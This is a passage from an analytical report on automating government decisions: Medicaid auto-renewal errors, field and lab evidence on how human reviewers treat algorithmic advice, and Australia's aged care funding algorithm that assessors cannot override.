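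The effect of automatic renewal is hard to measure, because states that renew more people automatically may also run better call centres or have simpler rules. Some evidence comes from 2023, when states began checking everyone's eligibility again after a pandemic rule that had kept people enrolled in Medicaid ended. *Unwinding Watch*, a tracker run by the American research group Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), recorded growing losses of coverage even among people who were still eligible. Texas, which renewed very few people automatically, had ended coverage for between 500,000 and 750,000 children by September 2023, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). That number is large partly because Texas is a large state, and some of the children had probably become ineligible,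 so automatic renewal would not have kept all of them covered. Stronger evidence came from a programming fault that prevented automatic renewal for people who should have had it.

### The household fault of 2023

On 30 August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, wrote to every state about a fault in some states' software, which assessed a whole household's eligibility at once when it should have assessed each person's. CMS's *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023) says this broke federal rules and most often affected children living with an adult on Medicaid. Children generally qualify at higher family incomes than adults, for both Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), a related scheme. In most states the limit for adults was at or below 133 per cent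 of the federal poverty level.

Take a mother and son whose family income has risen to 160 per cent of the poverty level, in a state where the limit is 133 per cent for her and 200 per cent for him. The state's data show that he still qualifies. The correct rule is

renew each person whose own eligibility the data confirm,

but the faulty software applied the rule

renew the household only if the data confirm everyone in it.

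Because the mother fails the test, the state sends the family a form. If she ignores it because she knows she now earns too much, her son loses his insurance, even though the state had the information needed to renew it.

Twenty-nine states and Washington, D.C. acknowledged the fault, according to *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*, a report by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. CMS made them stop ending coverage for the people affected and reinstate those who had lost it. On 21 September 2023, CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. That total included adults, although the Georgetown Center for Children and Families described it as half a million children. CMS told CBS News that a "significant number" were children but that it had no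 breakdown. It also would not say whether the people reinstated might lose coverage again.

This episode supports both keeping and removing the official. One wrong rule did the same damage in more than half the states, and a caseworker looking at the boy's file could have seen that he still qualified. But because the mistake was uniform, CMS could identify it and order a repair for everyone, so families did not have to appeal one by one, as recipients of robodebts did for years. The number of people reinstated also roughly indicates the value of automatic renewal, since nearly half a million people had lost coverage when the software failed to apply it to them individually.

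### Work requirements from 2027

States are now preparing to check hours of work, study or volunteering, which are harder to find in their records. The federal budget law of July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to complete at least 80 such hours a month unless they are exempt, for example because they care for a young child or are seriously ill. Most states that cover these adults must apply the rule by January 2027. The law requires them to use existing data where possible, so ex parte checks could spare many people the paperwork.

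However, quarterly wage records do not show volunteering, caring for a relative, or how many hours someone worked in a particular month. Michigan filled a similar gap by averaging. The law also requires states to renew these adults' coverage every six months instead of once a year, which doubles the number of times forms can go missing, as they did in Indiana's cash aid programme.

The new rule may also bring back the conditions for the household fault. The rule applies to adults but not children, so in more families the data will confirm a child's eligibility but not a parent's. States will need to test their software on such families before the rule takes effect.

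### Facts, data and defaults

Removing the official seems to help most when there is little to dispute about the facts. A machine is better suited to judging a car's speed than a claimant's intent to commit fraud. But even traffic violations can need interpretation. Most events that trigger Chicago's cameras do not lead to a ticket after someone reviews the images. Sutton and Tilahun also point out that a driver who speeds straight through a red light pays the same $100 as one who rolls slowly around a right turn, although the first is far more dangerous. An officer could let the second driver off with a warning, but the same discretion lets officers favour white drivers. Sutton and Tilahun propose different fines for the two offences, so that the distinction applies to everyone.

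Accurate data are also necessary, but the household fault shows they are not enough. The states had correct information about the children but applied the wrong rule to it. Texas hardly used automatic renewal, so good data could not have helped many people there either.

A third condition is the default outcome, or what happens if the person does nothing. It determines who has to notice and correct a mistake.

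| Process | If the person does nothing | Who must act to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid renewal when the data confirm eligibility | Coverage continues | The state |
| Medicaid renewal by form | Coverage ends | The recipient |
| Camera ticket with a fine | The fine stands and grows | The vehicle's owner |
| Robodebt notice | The debt stands | The recipient |

A default that keeps a benefit in place protects people who have moved, are ill or do not understand official letters. Judging by the income data from Indiana, these are often the people who most need the benefit. The default also gives the agency a reason to improve its data, because the agency pays for anyone it keeps enrolled by mistake. Under the opposite default, the agency saves money whenever an eligible person fails to reply.

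But ex parte renewal defaults to continued coverage only for people whose eligibility the computer confirms. For everyone else the default is termination, and the household fault put eligible children in that group. Designers of such systems have to examine what happens when the match fails, because most wrongful losses will occur there.

Cameras select drivers more fairly than police do, even though the default goes against the driver. Bias in selection can therefore be reduced without a favourable default, which matters more for the consequences of a mistake or a small offence. Chicago already uses a milder default for some drivers. A first speeding violation brings a warning with no fine, and about 622,000 of the three million notices the city sent to residents from 2016 to 2019 were such warnings. Drivers who never opened the warning owed nothing, but could owe $244 if they overlooked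 a later notice.

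## Experiments on human reviewers

Chicago has people check the images before it sends a camera ticket, and many governments promise a similar check when they automate a decision. But Michigan's investigators and Dutch benefits officials also handled cases a computer had picked out, and both wrongly accused thousands of people. Researchers have since used online experiments and court records to study what reviewers do with a computer's advice.

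### What governments ask of reviewers

Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the result, and ten of those concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. They don't define the term precisely, but it broadly means that a reviewer should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh other information too.

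Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies help agencies adopt faulty systems they ought to repair or reject.

An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by employing someone to approve everything. A right to human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and can wait while the wrong decision stands. Officials with real discretion often follow wrong advice and reject right advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition, for instance, judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Even the conditions for "meaningful" involvement may not help. In some experiments that Green cites, explanations made people trust a system's recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes. Training reduces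 automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green thinks the reviewers' task is close to impossible. An agency buys a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks them to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This argument is convincing when the reviewer and the computer work from the same data. It is weaker when the reviewer can gather new information, as Australia's compliance officers did before Robodebt. It also assumes that the system works well, and Michigan's did not.

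### When a check reduces errors

Whether a reviewer helps depends on the quality of the system as well as on the reviewer. Take a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, of which a share p is wrong. A reviewer corrects a share h of the wrong decisions, but also overturns a share f of the right ones. For every decision the system makes,

share wrong after review = p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × f,

so the review reduces errors only if

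h × p > f × (1 − p).

The table applies this to 10,000 decisions and a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and overturns 10 per cent of the right ones. (These figures are invented.)

| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 500 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 300 | 3,000 |
| Right decisions overturned | 950 | 500 |
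| Wrong decisions after review | 1,150 | 2,500 |

The same reviewer halves the errors of the bad system but more than doubles those of the good one, because the good system makes 9,500 right decisions that the reviewer could wrongly overturn and only 500 wrong ones to correct. To reduce the good system's total errors, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of them could overturn no more than about 3 per cent of the right decisions.

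Michigan's automated fraud findings were wrong so often that nearly anyone who checked the facts would have improved the results. But h was close to zero for errors caused by averaging wages, because the agency's staff followed the same rule.

An agency with a good system could send its reviewers only the doubtful cases. Suppose it picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, and these 1,000 contain 300 of the 500 errors. The same reviewer now corrects 180 errors and makes 70 new ones, which leaves 390, compared with 500 without review. This works only if the agency can tell which cases are doubtful.

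The number of overrides is little help in judging whether a check works. In the left-hand column of the table, the reviewer overturned 1,250 decisions, or one in eight, which would look like careful review in an annual report. Green notes that under European and British guidance, a reviewer who agrees with the computer too often may not count as real human involvement. That guidance would catch someone who approves everything, but it could also lead a reviewer of an accurate system to make more mistakes.

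A count of errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the 10,000 decisions are all benefit refusals, the reviewer in the left-hand column gives 300 people money the state owes them and 950 people money they should not have. That may still be worth doing if a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a wrongful grant (950 ÷ 300). It probably is for someone who would otherwise lose her home. If the decisions are all grants, the same reviewer wrongly takes benefits away from 950 people. An agency that wants to protect claimants could therefore have people check refusals but not most grants.

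### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers stop a computer from discriminating. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany playing applicants. They took a work test, adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and an honesty test, deciding how much to give back after receiving a loan that tripled in value.

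The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version was less accurate, scoring 84.5 per cent in the lending task against 91.7 per cent for the generic version.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done. The researchers assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to decide with the fair model's grades and 477 to decide with the generic model's, and told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

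The professionals followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, not much more often than by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model's recommendation.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals favoured women when working alone, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. They also preferred Germans when working alone, and the fair model did not remove that preference.

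Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, which fits the low rate of agreement. But a biased system can still do harm when reviewers do not defer to it blindly, because small nudges are enough if nearly all of them go in the same direction. A manager who saw staff disagree with the computer almost half the time would probably think the check was working.

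The experiment provides limited evidence about government because hiring and lending are mostly private decisions, and nobody's livelihood depended on the results. The professionals saw only a few lines about each applicant and could not consult a full file or contact anyone. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when to override the system and whether their past choices had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

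HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment with a similar result. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally well qualified, and their names and memberships hinted at their race. Participants chose once without advice and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices reflected the bias in the recommendations. Because the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, they could control how biased the advice was, but real systems may be less consistent.

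### Advice that confirms a prejudice

Reviewers may also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence and published experiments on it in 2023, which Gaudeul and colleagues build on.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had participants in the Netherlands assess teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the study found no automation bias. This test is narrow, because it would not detect people trusting both sources too much.

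A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also differ from other citizens in their training, or may have been guarded in their answers so soon after the affair. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to repeat the experiment now that the affair is less fresh, or in a country without such a scandal.

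If selective adherence is common, reviewers are worst at catching the errors that matter most for equal treatment. In the formula, h then differs between groups. A reviewer might correct 60 per cent of the wrongful fraud flags against native-born claimants and 30 per cent of those against immigrants. If the system had wrongly flagged 100 people in each group, 40 native-born claimants and 70 immigrants would still be flagged after review, and the disparity would come entirely from the human check.

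### Judges who override a risk score

The best field evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Many courts give the judge a score estimating the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain, which the judge is free to ignore.

Green cites several US studies in which judges often overrode recommendations to release people and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The unequal treatment is troubling on its face, but a high detention rate does not prove that the judges misjudged anyone, because they may accept less risk than the score's designers did.

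Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated each judge's skill from her strictness by comparing her with the algorithm at the same release rate. In an invented example, a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of the 800 miss court or get arrested. If the algorithm had released the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores and only 100 of them had missed court or been arrested, the judge's overrides would have caused 20 extra cases of misconduct without releasing any more people.

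The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released many defendants similar to those whom strict judges detained. Among defendants below a given score, the researchers looked at how misconduct rose with leniency, and extended that trend to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released all of them. They repeated this at different cut-off scores to match the release rates of different judges.

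They applied the method in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first in the country to use a pretrial risk score. NBER, which published the working paper, dates the data from October 2016 in its summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding it at random.

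Someone who overturns decisions at random overturns the same share of wrong ones as of right ones, so h equals f and the condition reduces to p being more than half. Random overrides therefore make things worse unless the system is wrong most of the time.

But the other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the score about as often and for similar defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state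 address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they were much more likely to detain other defendants who were low risk.

This study is stronger evidence than an online experiment because the judges were making real decisions, but its findings depend on how success is defined. Arrests partly reflect where police patrol. The study measures judges against the legal aim of preventing misconduct, but a judge who releases a mother so that her children don't go into care may be pursuing another aim. The results held for several definitions of misconduct and for defendants of different races, ages and education levels, which makes it less likely that such aims explain them.

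Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right for every decision-maker. An agency could, in principle, let only its best reviewers override the system. To find them, it would need outcomes for many cases and close to random assignment of cases to reviewers, and few benefit agencies have either. An agency could more easily teach its reviewers what the best ones look at, such as whether a defendant can afford bail.

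### Recommendations as protection

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without giving the judge new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used Kentucky cases to study a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025), who describes the research in *Who decides?*, notes that judges changed their decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same.

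Albright thinks the recommendation changes what a judge risks in making a decision. A judge who releases someone against the recommendation has to defend that decision alone if the newspaper reports that the person committed a new crime, whereas a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it. The same pressure would affect a benefits official who clears a claim the computer marked as high risk. If so, teaching reviewers about automation bias would not help much, because they may know the computer can be wrong and still find it safer to agree.

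Making reviewers answer for their decisions might counteract this. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility in organisations that use such systems, reports that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. But the effect depends on what they are accountable for. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Voters may punish a judge for one notorious release, but they rarely hear about someone jailed unnecessarily. Misconduct hardly changed, so there was little sign that the judges' extra caution improved their decisions.

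### When reviewers help

Some field studies are more encouraging than Green's overall verdict. He acknowledges one, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors. The Dutch compensation scheme offers similar evidence, since its full assessments recognised many parents whom the quick first test had rejected.

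Blind deference may also be less common among officials than "automation bias" suggests. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. How they used it seemed to depend partly on how well they understood it. However, these were the officials' own accounts. The bail judges would probably also have said that they combined the score with their own judgement, and people can do that and still get worse results than the score alone.

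Evidence from other professions is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. In another study, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew better when the guidelines did not apply. Radiologists who received a computer's predictions did not diagnose more accurately on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient.

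The most important factor seems to be whether the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks. The best bail judges and the Dutch case handlers had such information. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw the same facts as the generic model, so they could add only their own preferences.

The order of work may also matter. Green mentions experiments in which people had to record a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's suggestion, which improved the combined result. An agency could try this at little expense. In the Dutch benefits case, the official would have made a preliminary decision on the claim before learning that the model had scored it as high risk.

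### Time, incentives and authority

A reviewer with the right information still needs time to use it. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance on a computer's advice. An official who has to check 80 claims in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, which is enough to read a screen but not to wait for an employer to call back. If the agency introduced the system to employ fewer officials, it has little reason to give the remaining ones more time.

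Incentives can also work against the check. WISeR, a trial in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use artificial intelligence to help judge in advance whether Medicare should cover certain treatments that CMS, the agency in charge, considers prone to waste. A licensed clinician has to approve any refusal. A clinician who checks only proposed refusals can remove wrongful ones but can't add any, so in this respect the arrangement protects patients. But under the design CMS published in 2025, the companies earn a share of the savings from refusals. CMS planned to adjust their pay for quality, which may restrain them, but a clinician who reverses many refusals still costs the company money. How well the check works will depend on whether anyone outside the company re-examines a random sample of refusals.

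Reviewers also need authority, and a formal power to override is not enough if using it means breaking a rule or annoying a manager. The Dutch officials could decide each case, but they could not ignore the all-or-nothing rule on repayment. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for any override. Green lists this requirement among the things researchers should evaluate. It may stop reviewers from carelessly overriding correct decisions, but it also makes agreeing with the computer quicker than overriding it, even when the computer is wrong.

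### Who takes the blame

Keeping a person in the process also gives others someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

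Green cites Elish for the general pattern and gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies that produced the system blamed the officers for an improper investigation. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, said the technology had not failed: "What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

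Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, and anyone who knows that 24 out of 25 matches are wrong should look for other evidence before making an arrest. But the detective did not choose to buy the system. A department that gives its staff such an unreliable tool can expect someone to make this mistake sooner or later, and disciplining one detective does not change the tool the others use.

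Green's second objection is that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. His example is Austria's employment service, which praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that sorts jobseekers. When people criticised the algorithm, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. Such an arrangement lets an agency take credit for the system's successes and blame the reviewer for its failures.

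Another of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court required a list of warnings to accompany the score and relied on judges to use it with discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences. He is right about the general principle, though a court can reasonably find that a score made no difference in one case while expecting it to matter in others. His more serious complaint is that the court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness and responded by asking other judges to be careful.

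Some critics of facial recognition or predictive policing think that the state should not use these tools even if they are accurate. Even a reviewer who corrected every wrong result would not answer this objection. Green argues that better human oversight could make the critics' case harder to win, because the agency could say that it had solved the problem.

### Testing the reviewer before launch

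Green proposes institutional oversight rather than simply removing human reviewers. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to show in a written report that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that any human check works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green suggests that a city council could do this for local agencies, and that federal agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as they already do when they make regulations.

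The algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and tests show that the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can do most of the work, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was.

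To test human review of an algorithm, developers would first run a quick, cheap experiment to observe how ordinary people use the algorithm, then observe how the agency's own staff use it. After launch, the agency would record overrides and check them for racial disparities. When Green wrote, none of the policies he surveyed required testing the reviewer and the algorithm together before launch.

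Such tests would give an agency the values of p, h and f it needs to work out whether a review does more good than harm. The agency could assemble past cases for which experts have established the right answer, include some that the system got wrong, and see how its staff decide them. The results would still overstate how well staff review decisions if they had more time in the test than at work, or knew they were being watched. The civil servants in the third Dutch experiment may have behaved differently for a similar reason.

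A fair objection to Green is that he puts the burden of proof almost entirely on the algorithm. This leaves decisions to people by default, although nobody has shown that their unaided decisions are good. The Dutch grants officials who gave girls less money never had to justify their methods to anyone. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its work in other ways. But it can compare the options properly only if it also tests its staff on the same cases without the algorithm.

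## Australia's aged care assessment tool: assessors who cannot override

The American bail judges could ignore their algorithm, but assessors in Australian aged care lost that power on 1 November 2025, when the government launched Support at Home. The programme pays for services such as cleaning, meals and physiotherapy so that older people can keep living at home. A trained assessor still interviews each applicant, but an algorithm sets the amount of funding, and the assessor is not allowed to change it. The funding decision is therefore automated in substance, although on paper it is not, because a person signs it.

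### From the interview to the funding level

The assessor works through the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about the older person's physical, mental and social needs. It includes 11 clinically validated tests, which assessors use only where relevant, according to papers the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry in early 2026 that an interview can take up to three hours if the person's needs are complex, and that about 24 per cent of assessments take place by telephone.

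Assessors can also type notes in free-text fields. An assessor might write that the daughter who cooks every evening is moving away next month. The algorithm does not use these notes. They help the assessor write a support plan afterwards, but the daughter's move affects neither the funding nor the wait unless a scored question covers it.

The algorithm processes the answers in three layers. It starts with what the person can do, then considers how well their needs are already met, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar ones. Two women who both need help washing may therefore get different amounts because one has a husband who helps her, or because one also has dementia. The legal rules spell out the first two layers but leave out the regression equations used for the compounding factors, which are weighted sums like the Dutch risk score.

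The algorithm can place someone in one of eight funding levels, refer them to a separate home support programme or find them ineligible for ongoing help. Another algorithm sets their priority, which affects how long they wait. An assessment delegate, who formally makes the decision, then approves the result. When Senator David Pocock asked at the inquiry what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson, a department official, said the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Atkinson said the assessor's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers described the person accurately.

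Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 is worth A$78,106, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an article from The Conversation reprinted in the Hindustan Times. A result one level too low costs the person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. At an assumed price of A$100 an hour, that is about one to four hours of help a week.

*End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a petition on Change.org, describes one such case. The writer's partner has a brain tumour and was on level 3 of the old scheme's four levels. After a reassessment, the algorithm assigned the partner to level 3 of the new scheme's eight. The writer says this pays for a fraction of the earlier support, and that the couple will have to give up the physiotherapy that keeps the partner walking. One family's account doesn't show how often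 such cases occur.

### The case for consistency

Greg Pugh, who runs home support at the department, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar needs received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at level 4, then the highest level, but up to 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Recipients had also accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had received more than they needed. The department says aged care money is limited, and if so, generous assessments in one town make people elsewhere wait longer.

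The regional figures support him, but they don't show how much of the difference was unfair. A jurisdiction with older or sicker applicants should approve more top-level packages, so to measure the unfairness, the department would have to compare applicants who gave the same answers. Still, health alone is unlikely to explain a rate more than twice the national one. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may be unable to spend it when no local provider has staff. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, gave much the same explanation when critics raised a later underspend of A$1.4 billion, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

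The algorithm treats any two people with the same answers alike, but assessors still record those answers. Suppose two assessors see the same man differently. One telephones him and records that he can shower alone, because he is too proud to admit he needs help. The other visits, sees that he cannot step over the edge of the bath, and records that he needs help. The algorithm may then give him two different levels, and removing the override does not prevent this.

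Haste probably makes the problem worse. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two experienced assessors who had left their jobs described cut corners, a lack of training and unrealistic workloads.

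When people complained about wrong results, the department blamed the information assessors had entered, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The department is right that no algorithm can make up for false answers. But assessors then take the blame for results they cannot correct, which puts them in much the position that Elish called a moral crumple zone.

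An algorithm can also be consistently wrong. According to The Conversation's article, the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people and then find out which services led to good outcomes for people with different needs. There is no public evidence that anyone did this for the IAT. Instead, experts estimated how much support people would need based on their answers. If the experts underestimated a need, the algorithm may repeat their mistake for everyone with that need.

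The article adds that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that these errors compound. If each test were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the chance that all 11 were right would be

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57.

That overstates the problem, because few people need all 11 tests, an error in one score may not change the level, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The department could measure the combined error by having two assessors see the same people.

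In *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, published by Healthed, Laura Davy questions whether governments should automate such decisions at all. She asks what people lose when a computer makes decisions that ought to be difficult and made case by case. One loss is the ability to understand and contest a decision, which two people may both lack even when the algorithm treats them identically.

### Trials of a version that still had an override

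The department cites large trials of the tool, while Aged Care Guide reports evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both claims can be true, because the trials tested the questions and gathered data, and the government changed the algorithm's role afterwards.

| Date | What happened | Could a person change the funding level? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Assessors try the tool on actors in a small "living lab" overseen by Flinders University | Yes |
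| April 2023 | A three-month national trial begins and collects 22,002 assessments of older people | The trial gathered data for a classification that did not yet set funding |
| Before the 2024–25 budget | The government decides to remove the override | Yes, until the new law takes effect |
| 2024–25 | The department uses more than 200,000 assessments to adjust the algorithm | Yes, under the earlier law |
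| 1 November 2025 | Support at Home begins | No |

The department began work on prototypes in 2020. In February 2021, a royal commission on aged care recommended replacing the existing assessment processes with a single one, and the IAT became part of the government's response.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the national trial, mainly to judge whether they were suitable for building a classification that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It urged the department to validate the data further instead of relying on the firm's opinion alone. Its remit did not cover whether the algorithm could perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it affect funding. It understood that the department would test the model substantially and use the results to decide how far a person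 should keep the final say.

Before 2024–25 began, the government had already decided to remove the override, so that year's assessments could not have informed the decision. Pugh told the Senate that the decision was "made by government" but did not say who had proposed it.

The trial also produced little data on some conditions. Assessors used the incontinence and depression scales in fewer than 3 per cent of assessments, or at most 660 people per scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for them. Even so, an average estimated from 660 people has a margin of error nearly six times as wide as one estimated from 22,002, if the answers vary by the same amount. An assessor who could override the tool might have corrected for a badly estimated weight in an unusual case.

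Assessors also rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial. One of these was the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, designed for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. In its prepared answers for the launch, the department ruled out overrides for First Nations people too, and advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests instead. That advice can help only if assessors use those tests and the algorithm weights the results suitably.

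The people who worked on the early versions had some influence over the questions. In both the 2022 and 2023 trials, assessors told the department that they valued the free-text fields, and the department kept them. But the government did not consult providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has since compared the system to Robodebt. Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, said she felt "fury" at its conversion into a prescriptive algorithm.

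Henderson's objection shows how a later change can undo the value of an earlier consultation. While assessors could override the result, a missing question or a poor weight did limited damage because an assessor who noticed it could correct the result. Nobody had much reason to insist on a perfect score. Once the government removed the override, the same fault determined how much care a person received. The participants had helped to develop an aid for assessors, and the government could not fairly treat their help as support for replacing the assessors' judgement. It needed to ask them again about the version it meant to launch.

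Officials were still discussing overrides in the last weeks before the launch. On 14 October 2025, a senior official circulated notes on what the law allowed. Five days later, another wrote that some draft instructions still ran into "the authority issue". On 31 October the department issued a revised manual, which told assessors not to move anyone from, say, level 3 to level 4. Assessors could keep using the override only to recommend nursing homes and a few short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The department also prepared a script for phoning the organisations that employ the assessors. According to the Change.org petition, other released emails show the department warned Rae about the missing power three days before the launch.

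### What the Ombudsman found

In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", as Egan reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (2026). By April, assessors, families and advocacy groups had raised hundreds of complaints and concerns about the tool, according to *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement by MND Australia, an organisation for people with motor neurone disease. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation that month. MND Australia worried that he would look only at complaints and not at the algorithm.

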